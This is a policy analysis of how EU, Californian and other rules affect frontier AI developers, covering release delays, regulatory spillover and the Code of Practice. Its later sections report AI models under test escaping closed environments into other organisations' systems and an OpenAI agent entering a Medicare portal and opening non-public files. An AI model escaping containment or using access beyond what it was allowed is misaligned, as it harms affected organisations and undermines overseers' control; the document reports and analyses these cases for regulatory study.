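Companies threaten to leave more often than they actually leave. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, which was still a draft. Within days he said it had no plans to leave. In 2025 OpenAI executives reportedly discussed leaving California while the state's attorney general was reviewing the company's change of legal structure. The company denied planning to leave. That October the attorney general let the change go ahead and announced that OpenAI had committed to staying.

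In *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (Competition Policy International, 2025), Zach Meyers of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, explains why such threats are weak. A steelmaker that finds European rules too strict can ship its steel to another country. But a company that sells software over the internet already serves nearly everyone who wants it, so it can't replace its European customers by selling more elsewhere. Meta earned 22% of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24%, according to the annual reports he cites.

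Some companies have carried out threats to withdraw services. Google closed its censored search service in mainland China in 2010, and Meta has blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada since August 2023 because a new law would have made it pay publishers. Meta gave up one feature but kept its Canadian users and advertisers. A frontier developer is likewise much more likely to withhold a particular product than to leave a whole continent's market.

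Brief delays in release are even more common. Apple announced in June 2024 that it would keep its new AI features off European iPhones because of the Digital Markets Act, an EU competition law for the largest technology platforms. European iPhone users got the features at the end of March 2025, about five months after Americans.

Frontier developers have a strong reason to keep any delay short. Willison (2026) quotes Dean Ball as saying that a new model earns well for only a few months, so each week of delay loses part of that period, and that the companies building the most expensive data centres are counting on a worldwide market. Ball was criticising American restrictions on who could use new models, but the same lost revenue would discourage a developer from staying out of Europe.

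### How often Europe has had to wait

The best count of delays is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a June 2026 study by GovAI, an AI policy research institute. It covers 375 large language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each release reached the EU and the UK later than the United States, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason. The study has not been formally peer reviewed.

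| | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld | 11% | 7% |
| Meta's releases delayed or withheld | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model of the day | 71 days, web app only | None |

The data contain 68 delays and non-releases. This total apparently counts a model twice if it was delayed or withheld in both places, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 (82%) mainly to regulation. Nine others had a different main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product, and the remaining three have no clear explanation.

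Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where developers had trained on personal data. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using such data, and for years regulators had not settled what legal basis would cover training a model on text from the open internet. Developers had more trouble with models that handle images, sound or live video than with text models.

Britain kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the text of the law can't explain why the EU waited more often. GovAI thinks EU regulators enforced it more aggressively than Britain's and took longer to explain how it applied to language models. For example, Google opened its chatbot Bard to American and British users on 21 March 2023 but to EU users only on 13 July, 114 days later, after Ireland's regulator had asked for more information about privacy.

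The 71-day wait in the table was for Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic released it on 4 March 2024, when it was the highest-ranked model on Epoch AI's index, and opened its web app to the EU on 14 May. The delay affected ordinary users much more than businesses, because European software companies could build on the model through Anthropic's programming interface from the first day.

Delays became rarer. GovAI found no late arrivals in Europe among models publicly released in the first five months of 2026, although developers gave some specialised models only to selected organisations. GovAI suggests that American national security decisions, such as the June order to Anthropic, may now be a greater barrier for Europeans than European regulation.

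But five months without a delay is weak evidence. Together, the four companies averaged about four releases a month over the whole period, and at that rate they would have released about 20 models in five months. If each model still had an 11% chance of reaching the EU late, there would be a 10% chance of no delays. With 40 releases, that chance would be below 1%, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many models the companies released in those months.

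### Why the AI Act hardly appears in the count

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release. Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, took this as the main result. It is a fair summary of the past but weak evidence about future releases, because the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten months of the data, and the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026, after the data end. Until then, a developer that was unsure how to comply could release its model without risking a fine.

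The reasons for individual delays are also uncertain. Companies rarely publish their internal discussions, and a company that wants looser rules has an interest in blaming them for a delay it would have needed anyway. The study would miss a delay caused by European rules if the developer held the model back everywhere while it prepared for them, because Europeans would not have waited longer than Americans. The count also treats a minor update and a flagship model alike.

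Apple's new Siri shows how hard it is to tell why a company withholds a product. Apple launched the AI assistant in September 2026 but kept it off iPhones and iPads in the EU, though not in Britain. ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* says the exact reasons are unknown, and mentions both a dispute over the closed parts of Apple's system and the AI Act's transparency rules. SMARTmania's Czech report *Těšíte se na Siri AI?* says the assistant is available on Macs in the EU. The AI Act and the GDPR apply to Macs as much as to iPhones, but the Digital Markets Act's duties for operating systems cover only the iPhone's and iPad's, so that law is the more likely cause.

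Bloomberg's Mark Gurman, cited by SMARTmania, thinks Apple is also holding Siri back so that frustrated customers will put pressure on the Commission. He expects the delay to last about five months at best, until February 2027. If he is right about the motive, Apple is choosing to wait longer than the law requires.

Marketplace's *Regulating the tech sector in the AI era* (2026) reported in October that Meta's Muse and OpenAI's assistant, dots, had, like Siri, launched in the United States but largely not in the EU. These assistants act inside other apps and handle personal data, so more European laws apply to them than to a model that only answers questions. Delays may therefore be moving from the models to the products that developers build on them.

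### What each position can take from this

The evidence best supports those who want the developers' home government to regulate, if they mean the federal government. A frontier developer would find it very hard to leave the United States against the president's wishes. This should also worry anyone who distrusts that government, because an abusive order would be as hard to escape as a sensible safety rule. California can't stop a company from leaving, though it hasn't needed to so far.

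Developers nearly always release their products in Europe eventually, and usually without delay, which supporters of the EU's market power can cite as evidence. But the GDPR, the law that regulators enforced most firmly, also caused the most delays. While a product is unavailable in Europe, European rules on how it must behave protect nobody elsewhere, and Europeans miss any benefits it has. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) reports that John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, wants policymakers to treat late access as a drawback when they design AI rules.

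No case yet supports the fear, raised in the American dispute over preemption, that state safety laws will drive developers out. This weakens the broader argument that such laws hurt competitiveness, but only in part, because that argument is mainly about developers who stay. Advocates of a treaty seem to have less to fear from existing developers moving to a permissive country than from new ones emerging there.

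The AI Act's effect on releases should become measurable, because Britain has similar data protection law but no AI Act. Researchers could compare how often models reached the EU later than Britain in the periods before and after enforcement began. If the difference grows for models above 10^25 training operations but not for smaller ones, the Act's systemic-risk rules are the likely cause. If it grows for both, the cause is probably something else, perhaps data protection law again. At 50 releases a year, today's four-percentage-point difference is only two models, so researchers could quickly detect only a large change.

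Whether developers would move is harder to test, because the test requires a law that costs them enough to make moving worthwhile. California may come closer to passing one, since Governor Newsom released a report in November 2026 on how the state could strengthen its oversight of AI companies. If developers left after such a law passed, researchers would need to check whether companies too small to be covered were leaving at the same rate. If they were, taxes and house prices would explain the departures better than the law.

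## Whether one jurisdiction's rules have spread to others

A developer that stays in the European market has to follow European rules there, but it can treat customers elsewhere differently. According to the theory of the Brussels Effect, the developer will often follow the European rules everywhere, and other legislatures will copy those rules.

Similar rules in two places don't confirm either prediction. Suppose that in the year after a major hack, first one parliament and then another requires AI companies to report serious incidents. The second parliament may have copied the first, both may have reacted to the hack, or the same companies may have lobbied both for a text they could accept. A rule has spread only if conduct or law elsewhere would have been different without it.

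In *EU AI Act*, Greenleaf cites Anthropic as an example of a company that follows EU rules where they don't bind it, and Chile as an example of a country that copies them.

### What websites did after the GDPR

The best measurements of this spread come from data protection. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) followed 110,706 websites from a year before the GDPR took effect on 25 May 2018 to six months after. Most websites load material such as advertisements, videos and visitor counters from other companies' servers. Those servers can collect data about the visitor, and some store a cookie, a small file that lets them recognise the same device later. In 33 snapshots, the researchers counted how many outside domains each site contacted.

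They also sorted the sites by the location of the owner and the audience, since the GDPR applies if either is in the EU. The 68,567 sites with neither in the EU, about 62% of the sample, had no legal duty to change.

| Site owner | Audience | Does the GDPR apply? | Outside domains contacted | Outside domains that set cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the EU | In the EU | Yes | −7.6% | −10.4% |
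| In the EU | Elsewhere | Yes | −4.9% | −6.5% |
| Elsewhere | In the EU | Yes | −4.5% | −7.0% |
| Elsewhere | Elsewhere | No | −2.2% | −3.1% |

The figures show the immediate change when the law took effect, after allowing for each group's earlier trend. The drop in the last row is about 30% as large as the drop in the first, so the GDPR seems to have had some effect where it did not apply. But the effect was small. Sites in the last row had contacted an average of about 15 outside domains, so a 2.2% drop is roughly one fewer domain for every three sites.

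The decline was also brief. By November 2018 these sites were contacting more outside domains than before the GDPR. Their cookie use had returned to its old level by October, then fell again, as it did in the other three groups. Apple and Mozilla had just released browsers that blocked many tracking cookies, which may explain the second fall. Anyone who compared only May with November could have credited the GDPR with a change that browser makers may have caused.

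The study has no group of websites that were certainly unaffected by the GDPR, which Johnson (2023), in *Economic research on privacy regulation*, describes as a common problem in research on the law. Peukert and colleagues rely on timing instead. For example, they checked whether Facebook's Cambridge Analytica scandal in March 2018 could explain the results, and found that contacts with Facebook's servers fell much more in May, when the GDPR took effect.

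Some sites in the last row may have had European customers. The researchers identified a European audience by a national web address, an EU language other than English, or incomplete traffic rankings, so they could have missed an English-language shop's few buyers in Ireland. The owner of such a shop may have removed trackers because the GDPR applied or might have applied to it.

### A study that found little spillover

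For *Cost-Based California Effects*, Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week for two years from November 2017. Between April and July 2018, the policies that American users saw grew by about 17%, while those of European sites grew by about 60%.

Longer privacy policies did not always give Americans more rights, so Frankenreiter checked a hand-coded sample, which included 150 American sites, for nine things the GDPR requires, such as a right to have data erased. In October 2018, 52 of the 150 sites met more than half of the requirements for European users, but only 10 did so for Americans. In April 2018, Airbnb's American policy let any user ask for erasure, but by January 2019 it offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions".

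Seventy of the American sites had strengthened their policies for at least some users. Among these, the larger sites were more likely to give Americans and Europeans the same rights. This is some evidence against the theory that companies extend a rule to avoid the cost of a second version, because large companies can more easily afford one. Dating and adult sites were also unusually likely to extend the rights, probably because their customers care a lot about privacy. Google and Facebook, whose worldwide policy changes people often cite as proof of the Brussels Effect, were "outliers, not the norm", according to a summary in ProMarket.

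By contrast, Marotta-Wurgler and Davis (2024) found in *Filling the Void* that 75% of the companies in their sample used the same privacy policy on their American and European sites, which fits the cost theory. The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because a single policy can still reserve some rights for Europeans.

### Why frontier models are a different case

Websites can easily show different pages to visitors in different regions, so the Brussels Effect is less likely to appear in data protection than in areas where companies can't easily vary their products. The GDPR studies are therefore a better guide to rules on AI output filters, which can also vary by region, than to rules on training, where changes are harder to confine to Europe.

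Frontier developers' behavior is also much harder to measure. Anyone can count the domains a website contacts, and a sample of 110,000 sites is large enough to reveal small changes. There are only about a dozen leading developers, and outsiders can't see most of their testing and security work. The available evidence mainly covers which promises the companies signed, what they published and when.

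### The Code of Practice

The AI Act describes the duties for models with systemic risk in broad terms. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025, details how developers can meet those duties. Thirteen independent experts drafted it after consulting companies, researchers and others. Its chapters on transparency and copyright concern all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is for the most advanced models.

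Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have accepted the Code as an adequate way to show compliance. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does. Signatories expected less scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

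The table uses the list in the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 15 others |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Refused | Meta |
| Not on the list | Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai |

Meta said that the Code restricts innovation and that Europe was on the wrong path (Kroet, 2025). Companies that do not sign lose the legal certainty that signatories get, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). By signing that chapter, xAI gets this certainty for safety, but it must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties.

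These signatures show that most leading American developers want to stay in the European market on the Commission's terms. But they aren't evidence that European rules have spread abroad, because signatories promise to comply with EU law only for the models they offer in the EU.

### Two developers' safety frameworks

Anthropic and OpenAI had safety frameworks well before the Code. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, before the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. When the Code came out, Anthropic was using a version from May 2025 and OpenAI one from April 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025), which compares the Code's measures with company policies.

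A signatory to the Code must base its decisions about developing, releasing and using a model on whether the model's systemic risks are acceptable. It must also reduce those risks throughout the model's life and protect the model against theft, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025) sets out.

OpenAI and Anthropic already had rules of this kind. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before the company releases a model with "High" capability in an area such as hacking. If the capability is "Critical", the framework also requires safeguards during development. Anthropic sets security and release safeguards according to a model's level of capability. California's SB 53 requires a framework that covers similar topics.

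The two companies' frameworks apply to models wherever their users live, so an Australian benefits from them as much as a European or a Californian. But the companies made these worldwide commitments before SB 53 or the Code existed, so neither can have caused them. Meta's behaviour supports this reading, since it refused to sign the Code but has its own safety framework, which it updated four days after the Code came out.

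SB 53 led Anthropic to write a Frontier Compliance Framework for "SB 53 and other regulatory requirements", and Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary policy. This separation helps outsiders see which promises the law requires. The framework is not evidence that California's rules have spread to other jurisdictions, because Anthropic is a California company obeying a California law.

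The Code's influence would be easiest to detect where it requires something a company had chosen not to do. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the severe risks tracked by its framework and left it to other policies. The Code requires signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention. If OpenAI assessed this risk to comply with the Code and then, for no other reason, added a safeguard for American users too, the Code would have changed its conduct outside Europe. Outsiders might struggle to confirm this, because the Code requires signatories to publish only summaries of their frameworks, and only where this is necessary to deal with the risks.

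### Nine frameworks compared

The most detailed comparison of frontier AI rules is *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It covers rules up to June 2026, including six American state laws and bills: SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315, bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, and SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed. It also covers the Code's safety chapter, voluntary commitments AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and a model law Anthropic proposed in 2025.

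All nine ask a developer to

- adopt a safety framework
- publish it, at least in part
- assess the dangers of its models
- take measures to reduce those dangers

Almost all also require the company to protect its models against theft. They differ more in which companies, models and dangers they cover.

| | American state laws and bills | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Who has duties | Developers, and in Illinois and Michigan also outside evaluators. SB 1047 would have added operators of computing clusters | Model providers, with light duties for companies that fine-tune models |
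| Models | Mostly above 10^26 operations, from developers with revenue above $500 million | Above 10^25 operations, or smaller models that the EU designates |
| Dangers | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and serious crimes with little human control, and in most cases loss of control | The same, plus dangers such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights |
| Harm that counts | At least dozens of deaths, or more than $1 billion in damage | The death of one person, serious disruption of infrastructure, violations of rights, or serious harm to property or the environment |

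The differences suggest that the states did not simply copy the EU. Their usual training threshold is the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which he issued before the EU had agreed on the final text of the AI Act. CSIS says the order's threshold also became a benchmark for the Act's negotiators, though they chose one ten times lower.

CSIS also found that modest state laws close to existing company practice passed while stricter proposals failed. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely, but none of the later bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York contains this requirement. New York's legislators removed a ban on releasing models that pose too great a risk. They also dropped compulsory outside evaluation, as California's did in SB 53. Illinois, however, passed a compulsory yearly audit.

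### From company practice into law

Another plausible explanation is that legislators copied the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their frameworks in 2023, and 20 leading developers eventually joined the Seoul commitments, promising to write similar frameworks and to withhold models whose risks they could not make acceptable. The Code and the American state laws then turned much of this into legal duties. Anthropic says the frameworks required by the Code "build upon Anthropic's own Responsible Scaling Policy". This is the reverse of Greenleaf's example, in which Anthropic adopted the EU's rules.

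Anthropic also wrote its 2025 proposal to influence legislators. It wanted a law that would protect whistleblowers, forbid developers from lying about whether they follow their own frameworks, and apply only to the largest developers. It later repeated these requests when it described the federal law it wants. SB 53 does all three, and it also makes large developers explain how they take account of the industry's agreed best practices, so future company practice can affect what the law requires.

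But Anthropic has an interest in taking credit for good rules, and similarities between the texts don't prove influence here either. An expert report that Newsom commissioned recommended transparency and whistleblower protection in June 2025. New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act the same month. Anthropic's proposal came out in July, so it can't have influenced either one, although the company's older policy might have.

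Governments played a part in how the companies developed their practices. Before the first international AI safety summit in November 2023, the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies. The British and South Korean governments then arranged the Seoul commitments. Companies may have made these promises partly to head off stricter laws, in which case the possibility of regulation influenced them even though no particular law did.

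CSIS calls this mixture "coevolution". It notes that the same companies, campaign groups and experts took part in Europe and the United States. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, supported SB 1047 and then chaired one of the groups that drafted the Code. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University helped to lead another of those groups and co-wrote the California expert report. Because of this overlap, similar rules could appear on both continents without either government copying the other.

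This is the most convincing account of the American laws, although CSIS had a reason to prefer it. CSIS wants the federal government to build on the state laws, and the Trump administration would be less likely to do so if it thought they came from Europe. Some European influence is still possible, since an expert who worked on the Code could easily have used what they learned there when advising California.

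### South Korea, Brazil and Chile

Observers often describe South Korea as the first country to follow the EU with a broad AI law. Its AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's Act, it has special rules for AI in sensitive areas such as medicine, hiring and lending, requires labels on AI-generated content, and applies to foreign companies whose services affect people in the country. Large foreign providers must appoint a local representative.

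Korea left out much of what makes the EU's AI law strict. Its law has no list of banned AI practices like the EU's, and the maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000. The EU's maximum fine for banned practices is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Korean officials also promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

The Korean law requires companies with very large models to assess and reduce risks and to have a system for handling safety incidents. But the implementing decree sets the training threshold at 10^26 operations, the American figure, and adds further conditions. When the law took effect, officials reportedly said that no model yet met them all. Korea therefore seems to have followed the EU on everyday uses of AI and the United States on which frontier models to cover.

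Brazil's bill is closer to the European model. The version that its Senate approved in December 2024 prohibits some uses, imposes heavier duties on high-risk ones, and has extra rules for general-purpose AI with systemic risk. It defines that risk mainly by the effect on fundamental rights, so its emphasis differs from that of American laws on catastrophes. The bill would cover frontier developers. The maximum fine is 50 million reais for each violation or 2% of the company's revenue in Brazil, much less than a percentage of worldwide turnover. The Senate also went further than the EU by requiring developers to pay copyright holders for works used in training.

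Greenleaf's example is Chile, where a government bill from May 2024 sorts AI into four levels of risk. The EU's Act is commonly described the same way. This is good evidence of copying, because a country starting afresh would be unlikely to arrive at the same structure. However, the structure mainly concerns how organisations use AI, so a country can copy it without adopting the EU's rules for frontier models.

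A list of countries that copied the EU can also exaggerate its influence if it leaves out countries that considered the AI Act and chose a different approach. A fair count would include Japan, whose AI law of May 2025 promotes research and use and has no penalties for developers.

### The EU's own delay

Foreign governments can also influence the EU's rules. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI, such as software that screens job applicants. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for most uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and lifts. The Trump administration had been pressing the EU to relax its digital rules, so the delay could look like a concession to the United States.

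The law's recitals give other reasons, namely the late arrival of technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). These may not be the legislators' real motives, but there was also pressure from inside Europe. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause.

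Other parts of the reform suggest that Washington did not dictate it. The EU kept the timetable for general-purpose models, whose leading developers are mostly American. The reform also gave the AI Office powers of inspection and banned AI tools that make sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. American pressure may have helped supporters of a delay, but nobody has shown that the EU would have kept the old dates without that pressure.

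### What evidence would separate the explanations

For legislation, drafting records are the most useful evidence. Researchers could compare each version of a bill with the European text, company proposals and earlier American bills, and note when a phrase first appears. An unusual definition or a copied mistake is better evidence of borrowing than a shared idea such as incident reporting. Letters from lobbyists and interviews with legislative staff could show where the phrase came from.

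To study company conduct, researchers could send the same dangerous requests to a model through European, American and Brazilian accounts and compare how often it refuses. If a new European duty makes a developer add a safeguard, the test would show whether users outside Europe get it too. Researchers would also need results from before the change. Peukert and colleagues had data from before the GDPR, so they could conclude more than researchers who started after it.

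Companies that did not sign the Code offer a comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that signatories take 50% of the Code's precautions outside Europe before signing and 80% two years later. Over the same period, the figure for other developers rises from 50% to 70%. The estimated effect of signing is

(80 − 50) − (70 − 50) = 10 percentage points

The 20-point rise in both groups could come from new dangers, customers' demands or laws that bind them all. The remaining 10 points might be due to the Code, but the companies chose whether to sign, and those that did may have been planning to become more careful anyway. With so few developers, a policy change at one of them could also produce the whole 10-point difference.

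Relaxing a rule can also provide evidence of whether it affected conduct abroad. If the EU dropped a duty and signatories soon stopped taking the precaution in the United States as well, the European rule was probably the reason they had taken it there. If they continued, the precaution may have become routine, or customers or another law may have required it. Because the EU's high-risk duties were postponed, researchers have until December 2027 to collect baseline data on how companies treat job applicants and borrowers outside the EU, before the European rules for those uses apply.

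## Whether foreign rules reach models before release

The EU's influence over a developer depends on the developer wanting to sell something there. But a model can do harm before it goes on sale. Someone might steal it during training, a test might go wrong, or the company might use it in-house for months to write code and run experiments. A foreign government's law usually applies only once the product is on sale, so it may not cover any of these stages.

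This gap became a practical problem in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had entered Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that Claude models under test had entered the systems of three other organisations. Both companies had meant to keep the models inside closed test environments.

### When the AI Act starts to apply

A developer comes under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models when it places a model on the EU market. The Act defines this as first supplying the model for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity, even for free. Selling access over the internet counts as supplying the model.

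Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before that moment. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* points out that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The Act defines this kind of testing as a temporary trial of an AI system "for its intended purpose", such as trying out recruitment software on real applicants. These models did reach the real world when they entered other companies' systems, but nobody intended them to, so their testing does not seem to fit the definition.

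Other parts of the Act seem to apply earlier. The duty to notify the Commission that a model has reached the training threshold can arise long before release. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) notes that Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing those models as well as selling them. The Act's recitals, which help courts interpret the law but create no duties, mention measures throughout a model's life. They also say that a company's purely internal use of its own model can fall outside the rules, but that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

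These passages can be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, Article 55 applies only once a model is sold, and "development" means further work on a model that customers already have. On the broad reading, a company that sells such models in the EU must also manage the risks of its next model while building it.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat everything a provider builds from one large training run as the same model, whose life begins with that run. An unreleased version may therefore count as a model already on the market. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the models in the Hugging Face incident included Sol, OpenAI's flagship. If Sol was already on the EU market when the test took place, the exemption for work before release would not cover the test.

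### California's rule on internal use

SB 53 covers a large developer's internal use of its models, even if it never releases them. The developer's published framework must assess catastrophic risk from this use, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The statute specifically includes the risk that a model will get around the company's oversight. The developer must also send summaries of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, unless it sets another reasonable schedule.

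Under California's SB 53, the developer writes its own safety framework, and the state cannot forbid it to use a dangerous model in-house. SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed, would have required safety protocols and cybersecurity before training began, but SB 53 dropped those requirements. The federal FRONTIER Act would let officials suspend internal use, but Congress has not passed it.

SB 53's duty to report incidents might not cover the summer's events either. The Future of Privacy Forum's list of reportable incidents includes a loss of control that causes injury or major property damage, and a model deliberately evading its developer's safeguards. Copying files from another organisation's website injures nobody, so the duty would probably depend on whether the model had evaded safeguards in the sense the law requires.

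Foreign officials gain little from these reports, even when a developer has to make them. The summaries go to California, and the law exempts them from public records requests, so a regulator in Brussels or Canberra has to ask the company directly.

### The Commission's questions

Until August 2026 the Commission depended on developers choosing to offer access to their models. In May, OpenAI offered it access to a cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, but Anthropic had not offered access to its Mythos model after four or five meetings, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. An AFP report on Boursorama, *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026), says it took months of negotiation before the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, could test Mythos. The US government had restricted the model's distribution abroad,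 so Anthropic may not have been responsible for all of that delay.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. It reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright and their training data, and that separate requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

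On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology policy, told a conference in Dublin that the AI Office had started enforcing the rules. The same day Euronews reported that the office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, because it considered the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient (Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises the report).

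Reports differ on when the Commission first asked about the incidents in detail. Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent OpenAI and Anthropic specific questions about them on Friday 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). Bloomberg dates the inquiry to October. The October reports may partly describe the general requests from August, since Virkkunen listed the same three subjects in Dublin. KultureGeek's count of two requests to each company fits that explanation.

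In its later questions, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and security. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents as the Act requires, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. In her view, the companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

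KultureGeek reports that the companies' replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission has not announced a decision to open proceedings or found that either company broke the Act. Its spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

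### Whether an escape brings a model under the Act

The Commission says it will not police ordinary testing. An anonymous official told Euronews that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market. The official thought this had happened in the Hugging Face case, since the platform has customers in the EU. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, similarly told AFP that the Act can apply to any provider from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control has consequences for the EU's internal market.

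Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews it was "a bit of a stretch" to say a company had put an agent into service when the agent escaped during development. He also said the Act's drafters had not foreseen such escapes. Four members of the European Parliament agree with him that the Act does not cover research or testing, but they consider this a dangerous gap that lawmakers should close. One of them is Brando Benifei, who helped lead the Parliament's work on the Act.

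According to Euronews, the Commission compares the Hugging Face case to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison gives a reason to hold someone responsible for the damage, but it doesn't show that this law does so. A developer places a model on the market by supplying it commercially, and a break-in doesn't supply the model to anyone.

Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which points to the duty in Article 55. This argument is stronger because Article 55 expressly mentions development and both companies already sell models with systemic risk in the EU. Its main difficulty is that Article 2 exempts "any" research, testing or development activity before release. The companies have signed the Code of Practice, which covers a model's whole life, but the Code only describes ways to meet the Act's duties, so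 it cannot extend them to activities the Act exempts.

The table shows what would follow from each interpretation in three invented cases.

| Case | The exemption covers all work before release | The Act applies once an escape affects the EU market | Article 55 covers development by companies that sell in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company that sells in the EU uses a new model in-house, and nothing goes wrong | No duty to manage the risks | The Commission does not act | The company must assess and reduce the risks |
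| During a test, the same company's new model enters a German firm's systems | No breach of the Act | The Commission can act | The Commission can ask whether the company assessed the risk properly |
| A company with no EU customers has the same accident | No breach of the Act | The Commission can act | No breach of the Act |

The Commission's position would let it respond to accidents anywhere in the world, but only after they had affected the EU. Relying on Article 55 would let it demand precautions beforehand, though only from companies that sell in Europe. Either way, ordinary German law would apply to the break-in, so the firm could sue.

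A judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union would settle whether Article 2's exemption covers a model that escapes from a test. The Commission would first have to adopt a binding decision, such as a fine. The developer could ask the EU's General Court to annul it, and the losing side could then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. This could easily take several years. A challenge to a binding demand for information might bring the question to court sooner. But if the developers answer every question and promise improvements, they may never have a reason to sue, and no court would review the Commission's interpretation.

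### What Australia found out

Australia's experience shows what a government can obtain without a law like the AI Act. OpenAI had assigned an internal agent, without the safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. On 19 June, Australian time, the agent entered a statistics portal run by Medicare, the public health insurance system, and opened non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records or other personal information.

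Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from government papers. OpenAI's security staff had recorded the incident by 12 August. They emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after the company knew of it. The message went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where staff noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September.

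The 15-day deadline in California's SB 53 is about half the 29 days OpenAI took. But it applies only to incidents serious enough to meet the law's definition, and OpenAI would have reported to California officials. The law does not require a developer to warn a foreign government whose systems its model has entered.

Australia's parliament then tried to question the companies. A Senate inquiry wrote to Sam Altman and Dario Amodei asking them to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). A separate committee of both houses held a hearing in Sydney on 6 October. Altman declined to attend and sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports. Australian committees can summon people in the country but have no practical way to make someone in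 San Francisco attend.

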